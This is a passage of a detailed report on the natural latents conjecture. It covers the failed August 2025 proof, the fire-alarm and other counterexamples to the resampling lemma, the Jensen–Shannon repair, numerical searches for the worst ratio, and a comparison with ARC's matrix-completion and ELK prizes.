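The right-hand side is a product, so X1 and X2 are independent within the block, and B is an exact deterministic natural latent. The argument also implies that every exact stochastic natural latent is the block label with some noise added.

### Why the proof breaks down for a biased die

Wentworth and Lorell advised anyone trying the problem to think about 500 rolls of a die of unknown bias, followed by 500 more rolls of the same die. Barring extreme biases, any die can produce any sequence of rolls, so every pair of 500-roll sequences has positive probability. The whole table of joint probabilities is therefore a single block, and its label is a constant.

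For the two batches of 1000 coin flips, the constant has an error of 3.9 bits, while the stochastic error of the bias is about half a bit. The block construction gives a deterministic latent, but its error is much larger than the conjecture allows.

The chain argument fails for coins because the two ends of a line agree only approximately, whereas in the exact case equality passes along any number of lines. Batches with 500 and 520 heads are an ordinary pair of results from one coin, and they support similar estimates of its bias. So do batches with 520 and 540. But about seventy steps of ordinary size lead from a batch with no heads to a batch with 1000, and these two batches support opposite conclusions. Each step adds a small error, and the number of steps grows with the amount of data, so the total error can't be bounded by a fixed multiple of ε.

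Treating the improbable pairs as zeros doesn't help either, because the probable pairs form an unbroken band along the diagonal of the table, with no gap where it could be split into blocks.

### The terms of the bounty

Wentworth and Lorell said that a bound of 2ε or 3ε would be fine and that they would use their judgement about anything much larger. The size of the factor affects whether a theorem is useful. With batches of 1000 flips, a constant latent has an error only about eight times that of the bias, so a theorem with C = 8 would add nothing. With batches of a million flips, the ratio is about eighteen, and the same theorem would be useful.

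They probably weren't interested in a bound that didn't go to zero as ε did. They allowed a possible exception if someone could spread a constant term over many systems, so that the amount per system went to zero, but they didn't expect the problem to need this. The bound also had to hold for large ε, which ruled out approximations valid only near zero. This matters in cases like the coin flips, where ε stays at half a bit however long the batches are.

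Entries only had to be as rigorous as their own blog posts. They might also pay part of the money for a counterexample, depending on how thoroughly it ruled out similar conjectures. This was hard to assess in advance because they hadn't fixed C. For example, a distribution whose best deterministic latent had five times the stochastic error would refute a bound of 3ε but not one of 10ε.

### The Alignment Research Center's matrix prize

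The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, had offered ten times as much for exact problems two years earlier. In *Prizes for matrix completion problems* (2023), it promised $5,000 for an answer to either of two related questions. One asks whether a fast algorithm can tell if the missing entries of a square matrix can be filled in to make it positive semidefinite, meaning that it has no negative eigenvalues.

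The questions came out of ARC's work on heuristic estimators, algorithms that estimate a mathematical quantity from arguments that may fall short of proof. According to ARC's *Matrix completion prize results*, the contest was part of an effort to work out which properties such estimators could have and which ones alignment required.

ARC valued a negative answer as much as a positive one, and would pay for either an algorithm or a lower bound on the time any algorithm needs. The lower bound could rest on any hardness assumption in the literature. ARC expected a correct solution to be about as easy to verify as a paper at STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. It warned that it might raise its standards if it received more than five incorrect proposals.

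The matrix completion contest produced no complete solution. Paul Christiano (2023) closed it on 20 December in *Matrix completion prize results* and announced three partial prizes of $500. Elad Hazan received one for solving a related problem, Som Bagchi and Jacob Stavrianos shared one for an analysis they posted as a comment, and Shalev Ben-David received one for reducing the problem to computing a quantity called the gamma-2 norm.

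Much of the difficulty lay in how the running time depends on precision. With logarithmic dependence, each further digit of precision adds a modest amount of time, while with polynomial dependence it multiplies the time. The comment that Bagchi co-wrote under *Prizes for matrix completion problems* gives a reason to doubt that a logarithmic algorithm exists. A natural way to complete a matrix is to fill the gaps with zeros and then check whether the smallest eigenvalue is negative. The commenters knew only methods with polynomial dependence for that check, though they stressed that this was not a proof. ARC later added a note saying that it, too, strongly suspected the logarithmic version of the first question had no solution.

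*Polynomial Precision Dependence Solutions to Alignment Research Center Matrix Completion Problems* (Angell, 2024) presented algorithms with polynomial dependence for both problems less than three weeks after the contest closed. So the questions drew useful work from outside ARC, but the work that came closest to a full answer arrived too late for a prize.

An earlier ARC contest drew a much larger response to a question with no exact mathematical statement. ARC asked for training strategies that would get an AI system to report what it knows, a problem it calls eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered between $5,000 and $50,000 per strategy. ARC received 197 proposals and gave out $274,000 in 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions. The response was probably larger partly because the prizes were larger and partly because entering was easier, since a proposal didn't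 have to be a theorem.

### Thirty-two labelled coins

The replies to Wentworth and Lorell's bounty began with a commenter's example, meant to clarify the problem. There are 32 coins with five-bit labels, and the probability of heads rises in equal steps of 1/31, from 0 for the coin labelled 00000 to 1 for the coin labelled 11111. Someone picks a coin at random and tosses it 200 times, then another 200 times. X1 and X2 are the numbers of heads in the first and second sets of tosses, and Λ is the coin's label.

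The label mediates exactly, but the commenter expected its last bits to be mostly noise. They suggested keeping only the first bit, which records whether the coin favours heads or tails, and hoped its errors would be at most two or three times those of the full label.

A reply pointed out that this fails mediation, just as the bit recording the more frequent side does for the batches of 1000 flips. Even if we know the first bit is 1, we would expect about 190 heads in the next 200 tosses after seeing 190 in the first 200, but only about 110 after seeing 110.

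A rough calculation gives the errors, in bits, for each number of digits one could keep:

| Leading bits of the label | Mediation error | Each deterministic redundancy error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1.7 |

The stochastic redundancy errors of the full label are a little under half a bit. The first bit's largest error is therefore more than four times as big, which is outside the range the commenter hoped for. But the first three bits do nearly as well as the full label, so the conjecture holds comfortably in this example.

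Another participant plotted the distribution of heads for each coin and found that the curves of neighbouring coins overlap heavily, so 200 tosses are not enough to identify the label. A million would be enough, and the case would then be practically exact. With 200, somebody has to choose a cut-off. A general proof along these lines would have to show that a good cut-off always exists, even for latents whose values have no natural order and no digits to drop.

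### Attempts to merge the values of the latent

Several people tried to replace the cut-off with a general rule for merging values. One plan was to represent each value λ by the pair of distributions P[X1|λ] and P[X2|λ], divide the space of distributions into small balls, and keep only the labels of the two balls that contain the pair. The new latent is a function of the old one, so its stochastic redundancy errors can't be larger. If the balls are small, its mediation error shouldn't grow much.

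The hard part was showing that X1 nearly determines the ball. The commenter had fully worked this out only for the exact case. In the approximate case, almost indistinguishable values of λ can lie on opposite sides of a border between balls, and it is then uncertain from X1 which ball is correct. Larger balls have fewer borders but lose more of the information that the observables share. The commenter gave the plan to Gemini, Google's language model, which couldn't produce a proof.

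Wentworth, whose replies LessWrong collects in *All of johnswentworth's Comments + Replies*, contributed a trick that deals with the mediation half. Let f(Λ) be the full list of probabilities P[X=x|Λ], and let g(Λ) be the same list after rounding. Then

E D( P[X|Λ] ‖ P[X|g(Λ)] ) ≤ E D( P[X|Λ] ‖ g(Λ) )

The left side is the expected divergence when somebody updates properly on the rounded list, and the right side is the same quantity when they use the rounded numbers themselves as their prediction. Proper updating gives the lowest expected divergence of any prediction based on the same information, so the left side can't exceed the right.

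The right side is easy to control. If the rounded list is still a probability distribution and rounding never shrinks a probability by more than a factor of 2^δ, the right side is at most δ. The left side equals I(X;Λ|g(Λ)), the information about the observables that rounding throws away. The mediation error of the rounded latent then satisfies

I(X1;X2|g(Λ)) ≤ I(X1;Λ|g(Λ)) + I(X1;X2|Λ) ≤ δ + ε

This leaves the other half, a bound on H(g(Λ)|X1), which the borders make difficult. Wentworth tagged Alfred Harwood and David Johnston under the comment.

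Another commenter wanted to group pairs of observable values (x1, x2) that lead to similar beliefs about Λ, and to use the group as the new latent. Redundancy means that P[Λ|X1] is usually close to P[Λ|X1,X2], so the group guessed from X1 alone should usually be the right one. Someone replied to discourage this approach. A latent that is a function of the observables completely rules out many of their values, and the person replying thought these zero probabilities would make the KL divergences blow up.

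That objection was mistaken. A KL divergence D(P‖Q) becomes infinite only if Q assigns zero probability to something P allows. In the mediation error, Q is built from P's own conditional distributions, so wherever Q is zero, P is too, and the term contributes nothing. The commenter pointed this out, and the person who had replied agreed and came to think that functions of the observables were probably the right approach.

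The same commenter then ran into a different obstacle when testing the idea on two flips of a trick coin, which lands heads with probability k or 1−k. The coin's identity is a good deterministic latent when k is close to 0, but a constant is better when k is close to one half, because the two possible coins then behave alike. The commenter put the switch at about k = 0.08, where both latents have a largest error of about 0.40 bits and the stochastic error of the coin's identity is about 0.20 bits. The ratio of these errors is lower at other values of k, so a factor of two is enough for this whole family of coins.

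The commenter couldn't find a rule that would make the switch at the right place. They tried functions of the latent and functions of the flips, but neither switched when it should. They also considered grouping values of Λ by the distributions they give for the observables, but couldn't rule out a case in which many values give the same distribution for X2 but different distributions for X1, and all remain likely once X1 is known. They had informal reasons to think this couldn't happen, but no proof. Another participant built an example from XORs of bits in which the latent is a single bit, so it has no finer digits to drop.

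Another commenter asked whether existing mathematics, such as de Finetti's theorem, might help. The theorem applies to an infinite sequence of observations whose order makes no difference, and it guarantees a latent conditional on which they are independent and identically distributed. The commenter doubted that it would transfer, because it derives conditional independence from a symmetry, while the bounty problem is to derive some conditional independences from others. The observables of a natural latent also don't have to be identically distributed. For example, two coins with different biases have a natural latent if one bias determines the other.

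Nobody in the thread had completed a proof by 22 August 2025, when Wentworth and Lorell closed the bounty. They believed they had proved the conjecture themselves, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, and wrote that they would accept the $500 as a bonus. Harwood and Gillen had been about to try the problem, but decided to study the published proof and improve its bound instead. They found a fatal flaw in the proof, after which "Nope, nevermind" was added to the notice on the bounty.

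## The August 2025 proof and the step that failed

The attempts in the bounty thread failed at the borders between merged values. Wentworth and Lorell posted a proof on 22 August 2025, after most of four months' work, that avoided this problem by replacing the latent twice before merging any values. In the final latent, any two values either never occur with the same value of X2 or are interchangeable.

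*(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* states that a stochastic natural latent with error ε guarantees a deterministic one with error at most 9ε. For convenience, Wentworth and Lorell assumed that every combination of values of X1, X2 and Λ has positive probability. They expected that a longer proof could do without this assumption.

### Resampling the latent

Resampling replaces the latent with a fresh draw from its distribution given one observable only. Suppose someone who has seen X2 but not X1 draws a new latent Λ' from P[Λ|X2]. The new joint distribution is

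P[x1,x2,λ'] = P[x1,x2] P[Λ=λ'|x2]

In the bathroom example, this person looks only at the mirror, then picks a temperature at random from those that go with its state, foggy or clear. The draw does not use X1, so I(Λ';X1|X2) = 0 and one redundancy condition now holds exactly.

A lemma was supposed to limit how much the other two errors could grow. In *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, posted the day before the theorem, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) argued that if both redundancy errors of Λ are at most ε, then I(Λ';X2|X1) is at most 9ε. This is plausible because if Λ contains only information that both observables have, a draw based on one of them should look much like the original.

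The lemma concerns redundancy, but the same lemma also covers mediation, because the three stochastic conditions are symmetric. Together they require each of X1, X2 and Λ to make the other two independent. We can therefore treat X1 as the latent, with X2 and Λ as its observables, and resample X1 from P[X1|X2]. The result is

P[x2] P[x1|x2] P[λ|x2]

which is the same joint distribution as before. Applied in this way, the lemma gives I(X1;X2|Λ') ≤ 9ε. So the resampled latent has errors of at most 9ε, 9ε and 0.

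### Improving the latent and merging its values

The next step replaces Λ' with a Pareto optimum, a latent for which no alternative lowers one of the three errors without raising another. One can always choose a Pareto optimum that is at least as good as Λ' on every error. Since I(Λ';X1|X2) is zero, the corresponding error for this Pareto optimum is also zero.

Wentworth and Lorell treated this optimum as the minimum of a weighted sum of the errors,

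w0 I(X1;X2|Λ) + w1 I(Λ;X2|X1) + w2 I(Λ;X1|X2)

with positive weights. At a minimum, shifting a little probability from one latent value to another, for a given pair (x1, x2), can't lower the sum. In terms of derivatives, every value λ that is possible given the pair must satisfy

w0 log( P[x1,x2|λ] / (P[x1|λ] P[x2|λ]) ) + w1 log( P[λ|x1,x2] / P[λ|x1] ) + w2 log( P[λ|x1,x2] / P[λ|x2] ) = c(x1,x2)

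where the right-hand side depends on the pair but not on λ. This simplifies when one redundancy condition is exact, because then P[λ|x1,x2] = P[λ|x2]. The last term on the left disappears. Writing out the equation for two latent values a and b that can both occur with x2, and subtracting one from the other, leaves

(w0 + w1) log( P[a|x1] / P[b|x1] ) − w0 log( P[a] / P[b] ) = w1 log( P[a|x2] / P[b|x2] )

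The left side depends only on x1 and the right side only on x2. Every pair of observable values is possible, so both sides must be constant. The ratio P[a|x1]/P[b|x1] is therefore the same for every x1, and by Bayes' rule so is P[x1|a]/P[x1|b]. Both distributions over X1 sum to 1, so this second ratio must be 1 and P[X1|a] = P[X1|b].

If two latent values can occur with the same x2, they give the same distribution of X1, and we can merge them without increasing any of the errors. With one redundancy condition exact, the mediation error equals H(X1|Λ) − H(X1|X2), which doesn't change when we merge such values. The redundancy errors can't grow under any merger.

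After all such mergers, each value of X2 goes with exactly one value of the merged latent, Δ, so H(Δ|X2) = 0. Since X2 determines Δ, H(Δ|X1) = I(Δ;X2|X1) ≤ 9ε. The mediation error is also at most 9ε, so Δ is a deterministic natural latent. The factor of 9 comes entirely from the resampling lemma.

In the bathroom example, Δ would roughly separate the temperatures at which the mirror fogs from those at which it doesn't. The proof doesn't single out one of the many Pareto optima, so it isn't constructive, but one could find a suitable latent by improving Λ' in some fixed direction until no further improvement is possible.

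In the comments under the post, one of the two explained that Pareto optima don't have this structure in general, and that the resampling step is "load bearing". They had been trying to simplify the first-order conditions, and noticed that this worked if one redundancy error was zero. At the time they wrongly believed they had already proved that they could assume this, so the step that failed in October 2025 had already had one incorrect proof.

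### A gap in the Pareto argument

The second half of the proof has a gap separate from the flaw in the lemma. Let X2 be a fair random bit, and let X1 and Λ be copies of X2 that are each independently wrong 10% of the time. This is the trick coin example with the roles exchanged, so X2 is the coin and X1 and Λ are the flips.

Here I(Λ;X1|X2) is already zero, and each of the other two errors is 0.211 bits. If the argument were right, some function of X2 would do at least as well on all three. But X2 is a single bit, so its only functions are a constant and a copy. The constant has a mediation error of 0.531 bits, and the copy leaves H(X2|X1) = 0.469 bits of uncertainty.

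The proof fails at the step that uses a weighted sum. If a latent departs slightly from exact redundancy, I(Λ;X1|X2) grows only with the square of the departure, while the other errors can fall in direct proportion to it. For a small enough departure, the reduction in the other errors outweighs the increase in I(Λ;X1|X2), however large its weight w2 is. A Pareto optimum on the boundary, where one error is exactly zero, therefore need not minimise any weighted sum, and the first-order condition need not hold there.

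In this example, the errors of the best function of X2 are a little more than twice as large as they should be. That is well within a factor of 9, so the example doesn't contradict the conjecture. But it means that repairing the lemma alone would not have completed the proof.

### How the lemma was supposed to work

The proof of the lemma starts with a scaling trick. Let Γ equal Λ with probability p, and otherwise equal a constant that carries no information. Each redundancy error of Γ is exactly p times the corresponding error of Λ, both before and after resampling, so the ratio between the errors before and after is the same for Γ as for Λ. If any distribution broke the lemma, another would therefore break it with arbitrarily small errors, so it is enough to prove the lemma for tiny errors.

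For tiny errors, Wentworth and Lorell used the approximation

D(P‖Q) ≈ 2 Σ (√P(x) − √Q(x))²

with natural logarithms. The sum is the squared Hellinger distance, which is the ordinary squared straight-line distance between the two lists of square roots. This is much easier to handle than a KL divergence because it obeys the triangle inequality: going from one point to another by way of a third is never shorter than going directly.

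What remains is to find how far P[Λ|X2], the distribution that Λ' comes from, lies from P[Λ'|X1]. The route goes through two intermediate points:

- from P[Λ|X2] to P[Λ|X1,X2], a distance of at most √(ε/2), by one redundancy condition on Λ
- from P[Λ|X1,X2] to P[Λ|X1], also at most √(ε/2), by the other condition
- from P[Λ|X1] to P[Λ'|X1], again at most √(ε/2), because averaging both ends of the first leg over X2 gives these two distributions, and averaging can't increase the squared distance

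The total is at most 3√(ε/2). Squaring and doubling this gives 9ε.

Numerical results seemed to support the lemma. In *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, Wentworth and Lorell searched for the distribution with the largest error after resampling, and found a maximum of about four times the sum of the two original redundancy errors. They expected someone could eventually lower the bound from 9ε to 4ε. When they added the mediation error to the sum, the largest ratio was about one.

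In August, Gillen commented that the scaling trick felt like magic and that he was "kinda suspicious of it", although everything else made sense to him. Wentworth replied that he had been looking for ways to transform one permitted latent into another, and that scaling down all the errors was practically the first thing he tried.

### How Harwood and Gillen found the flaw

Harwood and Gillen, working on a project with the research group Dovetail, took about 20 hours to find the flaw and several more days to understand and verify it.

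The first sign of the error came when they looked for numerical evidence that a tighter bound was possible, before trying to prove one. Their program produced a distribution that violated the bound they already had. They had checked every step of the proof and were confident in it, so one of them was convinced that the violation was a numerical error and spent a full day looking for it in the code. Wentworth and Lorell had found similar distributions in their own searches, with almost all the probability on one outcome, and had also dismissed them as numerical error.

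Harwood and Gillen then repeated the calculation in sympy, a program for symbolic mathematics that can carry many more digits. The violation was still there. The error after resampling was more than 10 times the larger of the two original errors, where the lemma allows 9. (Sympy turned out to have a bug of its own, which sometimes dropped precision without warning, and they later switched to Mathematica.)

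The counterexample led them to the faulty step. The Hellinger approximation requires Q(x)/P(x) to be close to 1 for every outcome that matters, and P and Q can be close overall without meeting this condition. The scaling trick makes the distributions close by shrinking the probabilities of most outcomes under P and Q in the same proportion, which leaves these ratios unchanged.

Suppose there are two outcomes, one of which has probability z under P and z/1000 under Q. As z goes to zero, the two distributions become almost identical, but the KL divergence is about 5.91z while the approximation gives 1.88z. The approximation is too low by a factor of 3.15 however small z gets.

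In the comments under *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, Wentworth and Lorell first replied that the flaw might not be fatal, because the terms they had left out of the approximation also go to zero. But those terms shrink only as fast as the term they kept, so they never become negligible relative to it. After studying the code, Wentworth and Lorell accepted the criticism. Within a few updates, they gave a more than 80% chance that this was a fundamental and fatal flaw for a large part of their theory.

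### Resampling a fire alarm

A simple example shows what goes wrong. Let X1 record whether a building is on fire, and let X2 record whether its alarm is sounding. The alarm sounds in every fire, and false alarms are as common as fires. With t for a small probability, the possible cases are:

| Fire (X1) | Alarm (X2) | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | t |
| No | Yes | t |
| No | No | 1 − 2t |

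Let Λ be whether there is a fire. Both I(X1;X2|Λ) and I(Λ;X2|X1) are zero, because Λ is a copy of X1. The only nonzero error is I(Λ;X1|X2). The alarm sounds with probability 2t, and someone who hears it has one bit of uncertainty about the fire, so this error is 2t bits.

Now resample Λ from the alarm. If the alarm is silent, Λ' is always "no fire". If it sounds, Λ' is decided by a fair coin. Consider someone who knows that there is no fire. Before they hear anything about the alarm, they give Λ' = "fire" a probability of about t/2. If they learn that the alarm is sounding, this jumps to one half. The jump is rare, but when Λ' does come out as "fire", the alarm has raised its probability by a factor of about 1/t, which counts for about log2(1/t) bits. The redundancy error after resampling is

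I(Λ';X2|X1) ≈ (t/2) (log2(1/t) + 0.44)

and the mediation error rises from zero to the same value. Dividing by the original error of 2t gives the ratio:

| Probability of a fire | Error after resampling ÷ original error |
|---|---|
| 1 in a thousand | 2.6 |
| 1 in a million | 5.1 |
| 1 in a trillion | 10.1 |
| 1 in 10^90 | 75 |

The ratio grows without limit as fires become rarer, so no constant can replace the 9 in the lemma. But it grows very slowly, and passes 9 only when the probability of a fire is about one in 50 billion, so numerical searches could easily miss the problem, and the cases that did turn up looked like rounding errors. The lemma assumes that no probability is exactly zero, but giving the impossible cases a negligible probability would hardly change the errors.

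Resampling from whichever observable gives the better result does not fix the step in general. It would work here, because resampling from the fire does no harm. But suppose there are two independent buildings, and X1 consists of the fire in one and the alarm in the other, while X2 consists of the remaining fire and alarm. If Λ records both fires, resampling from either observable makes the errors grow by an unbounded factor.

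None of this refutes the conjecture, because whether there is a fire is already a good deterministic natural latent, with an error of 2t. The construction in the proof turns a good latent into a worse one.

### The counterexamples from the comments

Lorell helped Harwood and Gillen to strengthen their counterexamples until the ratio was unbounded. The family that appeared in the comments has three binary variables, so there are eight probabilities, written in terms of a, b, c, d and r. One arrangement that reproduces the reported limit is:

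| X1 | X2 | Λ = 0 | Λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | a | a |
| 0 | 1 | c | c |
| 1 | 0 | rb | b |
| 1 | 1 | d | c |

The value of d is chosen to make the total 1. With a = 0.25 and b = 10c, the ratio of the error after resampling to the sum of the two original redundancy errors tends to 5(r+1)/11 as c goes to zero. Since r can be arbitrarily large, so can the ratio.

The mechanism is the same as in the fire alarm example. When X1 = 1 and X2 = 0, which is very rare, the original latent is almost always 0, as it is in nearly all other cases with X1 = 1. But given only X2 = 0, the latent is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Resampling therefore sets Λ' to 1 in half of these rare cases, a value that someone who knew only that X1 = 1 would have thought practically impossible.

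An example in the comments uses a = 0.25, b = 10^-90, c = 10^-91 and r = 20 million, which makes the ratio about 137 for the arrangement above. The limit for that value of r is about nine million, but the ratio approaches it so slowly that even probabilities of 10^-91 are far too large to bring the ratio close to it.

This family disproves the lemma as Wentworth and Lorell stated it, but its latent has a mediation error of about 0.69 bits, so it isn't close to natural, and the theorem only needs the lemma for natural latents. Harwood and Gillen also had an example that took mediation into account. In it, the error after resampling was 9.77 times the largest of the three original errors, or 3.39 times their sum. Wentworth and Lorell's searches had suggested that the error would be about equal to the sum. Soon afterwards, Harwood and Gillen posted another example in which the ratio goes to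 infinity. The fire alarm example also works when mediation is taken into account, because its original mediation error is zero.

### Applying both redundancy conditions in turn

Wentworth and Lorell looked for a repair by trying to simplify the counterexamples, to understand why they worked, and by reconsidering whether the KL divergence was the right way to measure errors.

One idea was to measure only how well a model predicts the observables, by summing over the latent before taking the divergence. A commenter pointed out that this makes the redundancy conditions trivial, because summing P[X1,X2] P[Λ|X1] over Λ gives P[X1,X2] for any latent, so the error is always zero. Another commenter noted that it could also hide mediation errors, since a latent might predict the observables badly for each of its values but well on average. That would be a problem for an agent that learns the latent's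 value and then relies on the prediction. Wentworth and Lorell agreed that this form of the measure didn't work for redundancy.

A more successful idea was to bound the error from forcing a distribution to satisfy one condition and then another. Write X for the pair (X1, X2), and define

Q = P[X] P[Λ|X1]

S = P[X] P[Λ|X2]

R = P[X] Q[Λ|X2]

Q is what P becomes when we make the latent depend on X1 alone, and S is what it becomes when we make the latent depend on X2 alone. R is the result of doing both in turn, first with X1 and then with X2. The inequality they proved is

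D(P‖R) ≤ D(P‖Q) + D(P‖S)

The two terms on the right are the redundancy errors of the original latent, so the errors simply add up, with no extra factor. The proof has two steps:

D(P‖R) = D(P‖S) + D(S‖R)

D(S‖R) ≤ D(P‖Q)

The equality holds because the latent depends only on X2 in both S and R, and S uses the true P[Λ|X2]. The inequality holds because redrawing the latent from its distribution given X2 turns P into S and Q into R, and processing two distributions in the same way can't make them easier to tell apart.

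Wentworth and Lorell found the proof one night after "some back and forth" with a language model. The one who reported it said the experience slightly raised his estimate of how useful such models were for his work. They didn't record which steps came from the model.

The inequality isn't enough to restore the lemma. Resampling the latent from X1 gives a new joint distribution Q, whose remaining redundancy error is D(Q‖R). The inequality instead bounds D(P‖R), which is an average weighted by P rather than Q.

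In the fire alarm example, with the alarm as X1 and the fire as X2, D(P‖R) is about 1.7t, which is below the bound of 2t. But D(Q‖R) is still the error that grows like (t/2) log2(1/t). This larger error comes from cases where the latent has the value "fire" although there is no fire. These cases never occur under P, so they don't affect an average over P, but they occur with probability t/2 under Q.

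Wentworth and Lorell had hoped for a similar inequality for any sequence of diagrams. Lorell found numerical counterexamples to the most general version. A version that combines one redundancy condition with mediation passed a quick test, but Wentworth and Lorell proved only the case with two redundancy conditions.

### The version with the Jensen–Shannon divergence

On 31 October 2025, about two weeks after the flaw came to light, Lorell (2025), in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, proved a version of the lemma with a different measure of error. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each of two distributions with their average:

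JS(U,V) = ½ D(U‖M) + ½ D(V‖M), where M = (U+V)/2

Suppose someone picks U or V by tossing a fair coin and then draws a sample from it. JS(U,V) is the information the sample gives about which distribution it came from, so it is at most one bit. The square root of JS(U,V) obeys the triangle inequality exactly. This makes the scaling trick and the Hellinger approximation unnecessary, and the rest of the argument can proceed much as before.

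Let ε1, ε2 and ε_med be the errors of the original latent in this measure, where ε1 is the error of P[X] P[Λ|X1] and ε2 that of P[X] P[Λ|X2]. If we resample from X1, the redundancy error for X1 becomes zero, and the other two errors satisfy

remaining redundancy error ≤ (2√ε1 + √ε2)²

mediation error ≤ (2√ε1 + √ε_med)²

When all three original errors are ε, both bounds come to 9ε, the same as in the failed lemma. A looser but simpler bound is five times the sum of the original errors.

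This measure behaves better in the fire alarm example, where the original error is about 0.62t bits and the error after resampling is about 0.56t. The factor of log2(1/t) disappears because an outcome that is nearly impossible under one distribution can add only a limited amount to a Jensen–Shannon divergence. One commenter explained the problem in much the same way, noting that the original conditions weight errors by P while the conclusion weights them by the resampled distribution, and that an outcome can be rare under P but much more common after resampling.

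Lorell tested the bounds numerically on three binary variables, using random sampling and a search designed to break them, and found no violations. Another commenter had Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, write a separate search, which also found none. The second search adds little evidence, because the commenter hadn't read the code and similar searches had missed the problem with the original lemma. The proof is better evidence than any of these tests.

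A small KL error implies a small Jensen–Shannon error, since JS(P,Q) is never more than half of D(P‖Q), but a small Jensen–Shannon error doesn't imply a small KL error. We can therefore start with a latent whose KL errors are small and resample it to get one whose Jensen–Shannon errors are small, but we can't convert these back into KL errors that are larger by at most a constant factor. If we could, the original lemma would be true.

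The alternative was to switch the whole theory to the new measure. Lorell wasn't sure that was right and wanted a better justification for any choice of error measure. Some commenters thought the KL divergence was the principled option because it has a clear meaning. It measures how much worse prediction or compression gets when it uses the wrong distribution. One would expect minds to prefer models that keep this loss low.

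Switching to the Jensen–Shannon divergence would also have required new proofs. The second half of the August argument depends on logarithms of probabilities that separate into a part with x1 and a part with x2. The logarithms in a Jensen–Shannon divergence don't separate this way because they contain averages of two distributions. The gap in the Pareto argument would also have remained. Harwood and Gillen later wrote that the conjecture "seems to be true" under this divergence and counted that in the divergence's favour, but Lorell's result covers only the resampling step.

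Because the proof had failed, the original conjecture was open again. Harwood and Gillen went back to the bounty problem. Harwood reported in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* that, in early numerical results, the best deterministic latent never seemed to be more than twice as bad as the best stochastic one.

The correction appeared immediately in the comments under the lemma, but was added to the theorem's post only later. A copy of that post from the end of June 2026, eight months after Harwood and Gillen reported the flaw, apparently has no warning at the top. The post now begins with a note from Wentworth and Lorell saying that one step was invalid and that they couldn't repair it, followed by a link to the new proof of August 2026.

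## The numerical search for a counterexample

After the August 2025 proof failed, Harwood and Gillen worked part-time on the conjecture for several months, trying both to prove and to refute it. The Advanced Research + Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, paid for Harwood's share of the work. On 8 January 2026, Harwood and Gillen reported that in the worst case they could find, the best deterministic latent has about 1.82 times the summed error of the best stochastic latent.

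The conjecture only requires the constant C to be finite, so refuting it takes ratios that grow without limit, as they did for the resampling lemma when fires became rarer. A single distribution with a high ratio wouldn't be enough, so the search was for any sign that the ratio keeps growing.

### Constant and copy latents

Two kinds of deterministic latent are available for every pair of observables.

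- A constant latent has only a mediation error, which is I(X1;X2).
- A copy of X1 has only a redundancy error, the H(X1|X2) bits that someone who sees only X2 is missing. For a copy of X2, the error is H(X2|X1).

Each of these latents has at most one nonzero error, so its largest error and its sum of errors are the same. Every distribution therefore has a deterministic latent with an error of at most

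min[ I(X1;X2), H(X1|X2), H(X2|X1) ]

The constant does well when the observables are nearly independent, and a copy does well when one observable nearly determines the other. If the conjecture fails for simple distributions, it probably fails somewhere between these two cases.

### A fair bit sent through a noisy channel

Harwood and Gillen's main test case is a fair bit X1 and a second bit X2, which is X1 after a noisy channel has flipped it with probability q. Both bits are fair, so the table of joint probabilities has even marginals. Write h(q) for the entropy of a bit that is 1 with probability q. A copy then has an error of h(q), and the constant has an error of 1 − h(q). At q = 0.11,

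h(0.11) = 0.11 × 3.184 + 0.89 × 0.168 = 0.350 + 0.150 = 0.500

so both latents cost half a bit. At any other q below one half, one of them is cheaper. When Harwood and Gillen had a computer look for the best deterministic latent, its error followed the cheaper of the two all the way along.

A stochastic latent can do better by randomly choosing which bit to copy. At q = 0.11, the best one the search found is equivalent to copying X1 45% of the time, copying X2 45% of the time, and tossing a fair coin the remaining 10%, without recording which was done. If the two bits agree, this latent matches them about 95% of the time. If they differ, it is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Its mediation error is 0.072 bits and each redundancy error is 0.102 bits, for a total of 0.275 bits. The best deterministic latent has a total error of 0.500 bits, which is 1.82 times as large.

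The same calculation for other channels shows how the ratio rises and falls. The errors are sums, in bits.

| Flip probability | Constant | Copy | Best stochastic latent found | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.714 | 0.286 | 0.198 | 1.44 |
| 0.11 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.275 | 1.82 |
| 0.18 | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.268 | 1.19 |
| 0.25 | 0.189 | 0.811 | 0.189 | 1 |

The third row is the example from the start of this report, two flips of a trick coin that differ 18% of the time. From q = 0.25 upwards, the best stochastic latent is a coin toss unrelated to either bit. That is a constant with noise added, so stochastic latents no longer have any advantage.

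### The near-proof for two fair bits

For this family, Harwood and Gillen came close to a proof. They first observed in their numerical results that the best latent always has the form just described: it matches the two bits with some probability u when they agree, and is a fair coin toss when they don't. That leaves only u to choose. Let m = (1−q)u + q/2, the probability that the latent matches X1. The sum of the three errors then simplifies to

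4h(m) − 3(1−q)h(u) − h(q) − 3q

and setting its derivative to zero gives

( m/(1−m) )⁴ = ( u/(1−u) )³

One solution is u = 1/2, the coin toss. Dividing out this solution leaves an equation of degree six in u, and Mathematica identified the root with the lowest error "with some cajoling". Harwood and Gillen then allowed all four of the latent's probabilities to vary again and found from the second derivatives that every small change to the latent increases the total error.

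This makes the latent a local minimum. A proof also has to rule out a quite different latent with a lower total, which would make the ratio higher than 1.82. Harwood and Gillen thought this would not be too hard to do by comparing the errors at the other points where the derivatives vanish, but they hadn't done it. They also kept the latent binary for simplicity, so the near-proof doesn't show whether a latent with more values could do better.

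### Uneven marginals and larger tables

When Harwood and Gillen made one or both bits unfair, the curves changed but the worst ratio didn't seem to increase. Another deterministic latent now sometimes did better than both the constant and the copy, though never by an extremely large margin.

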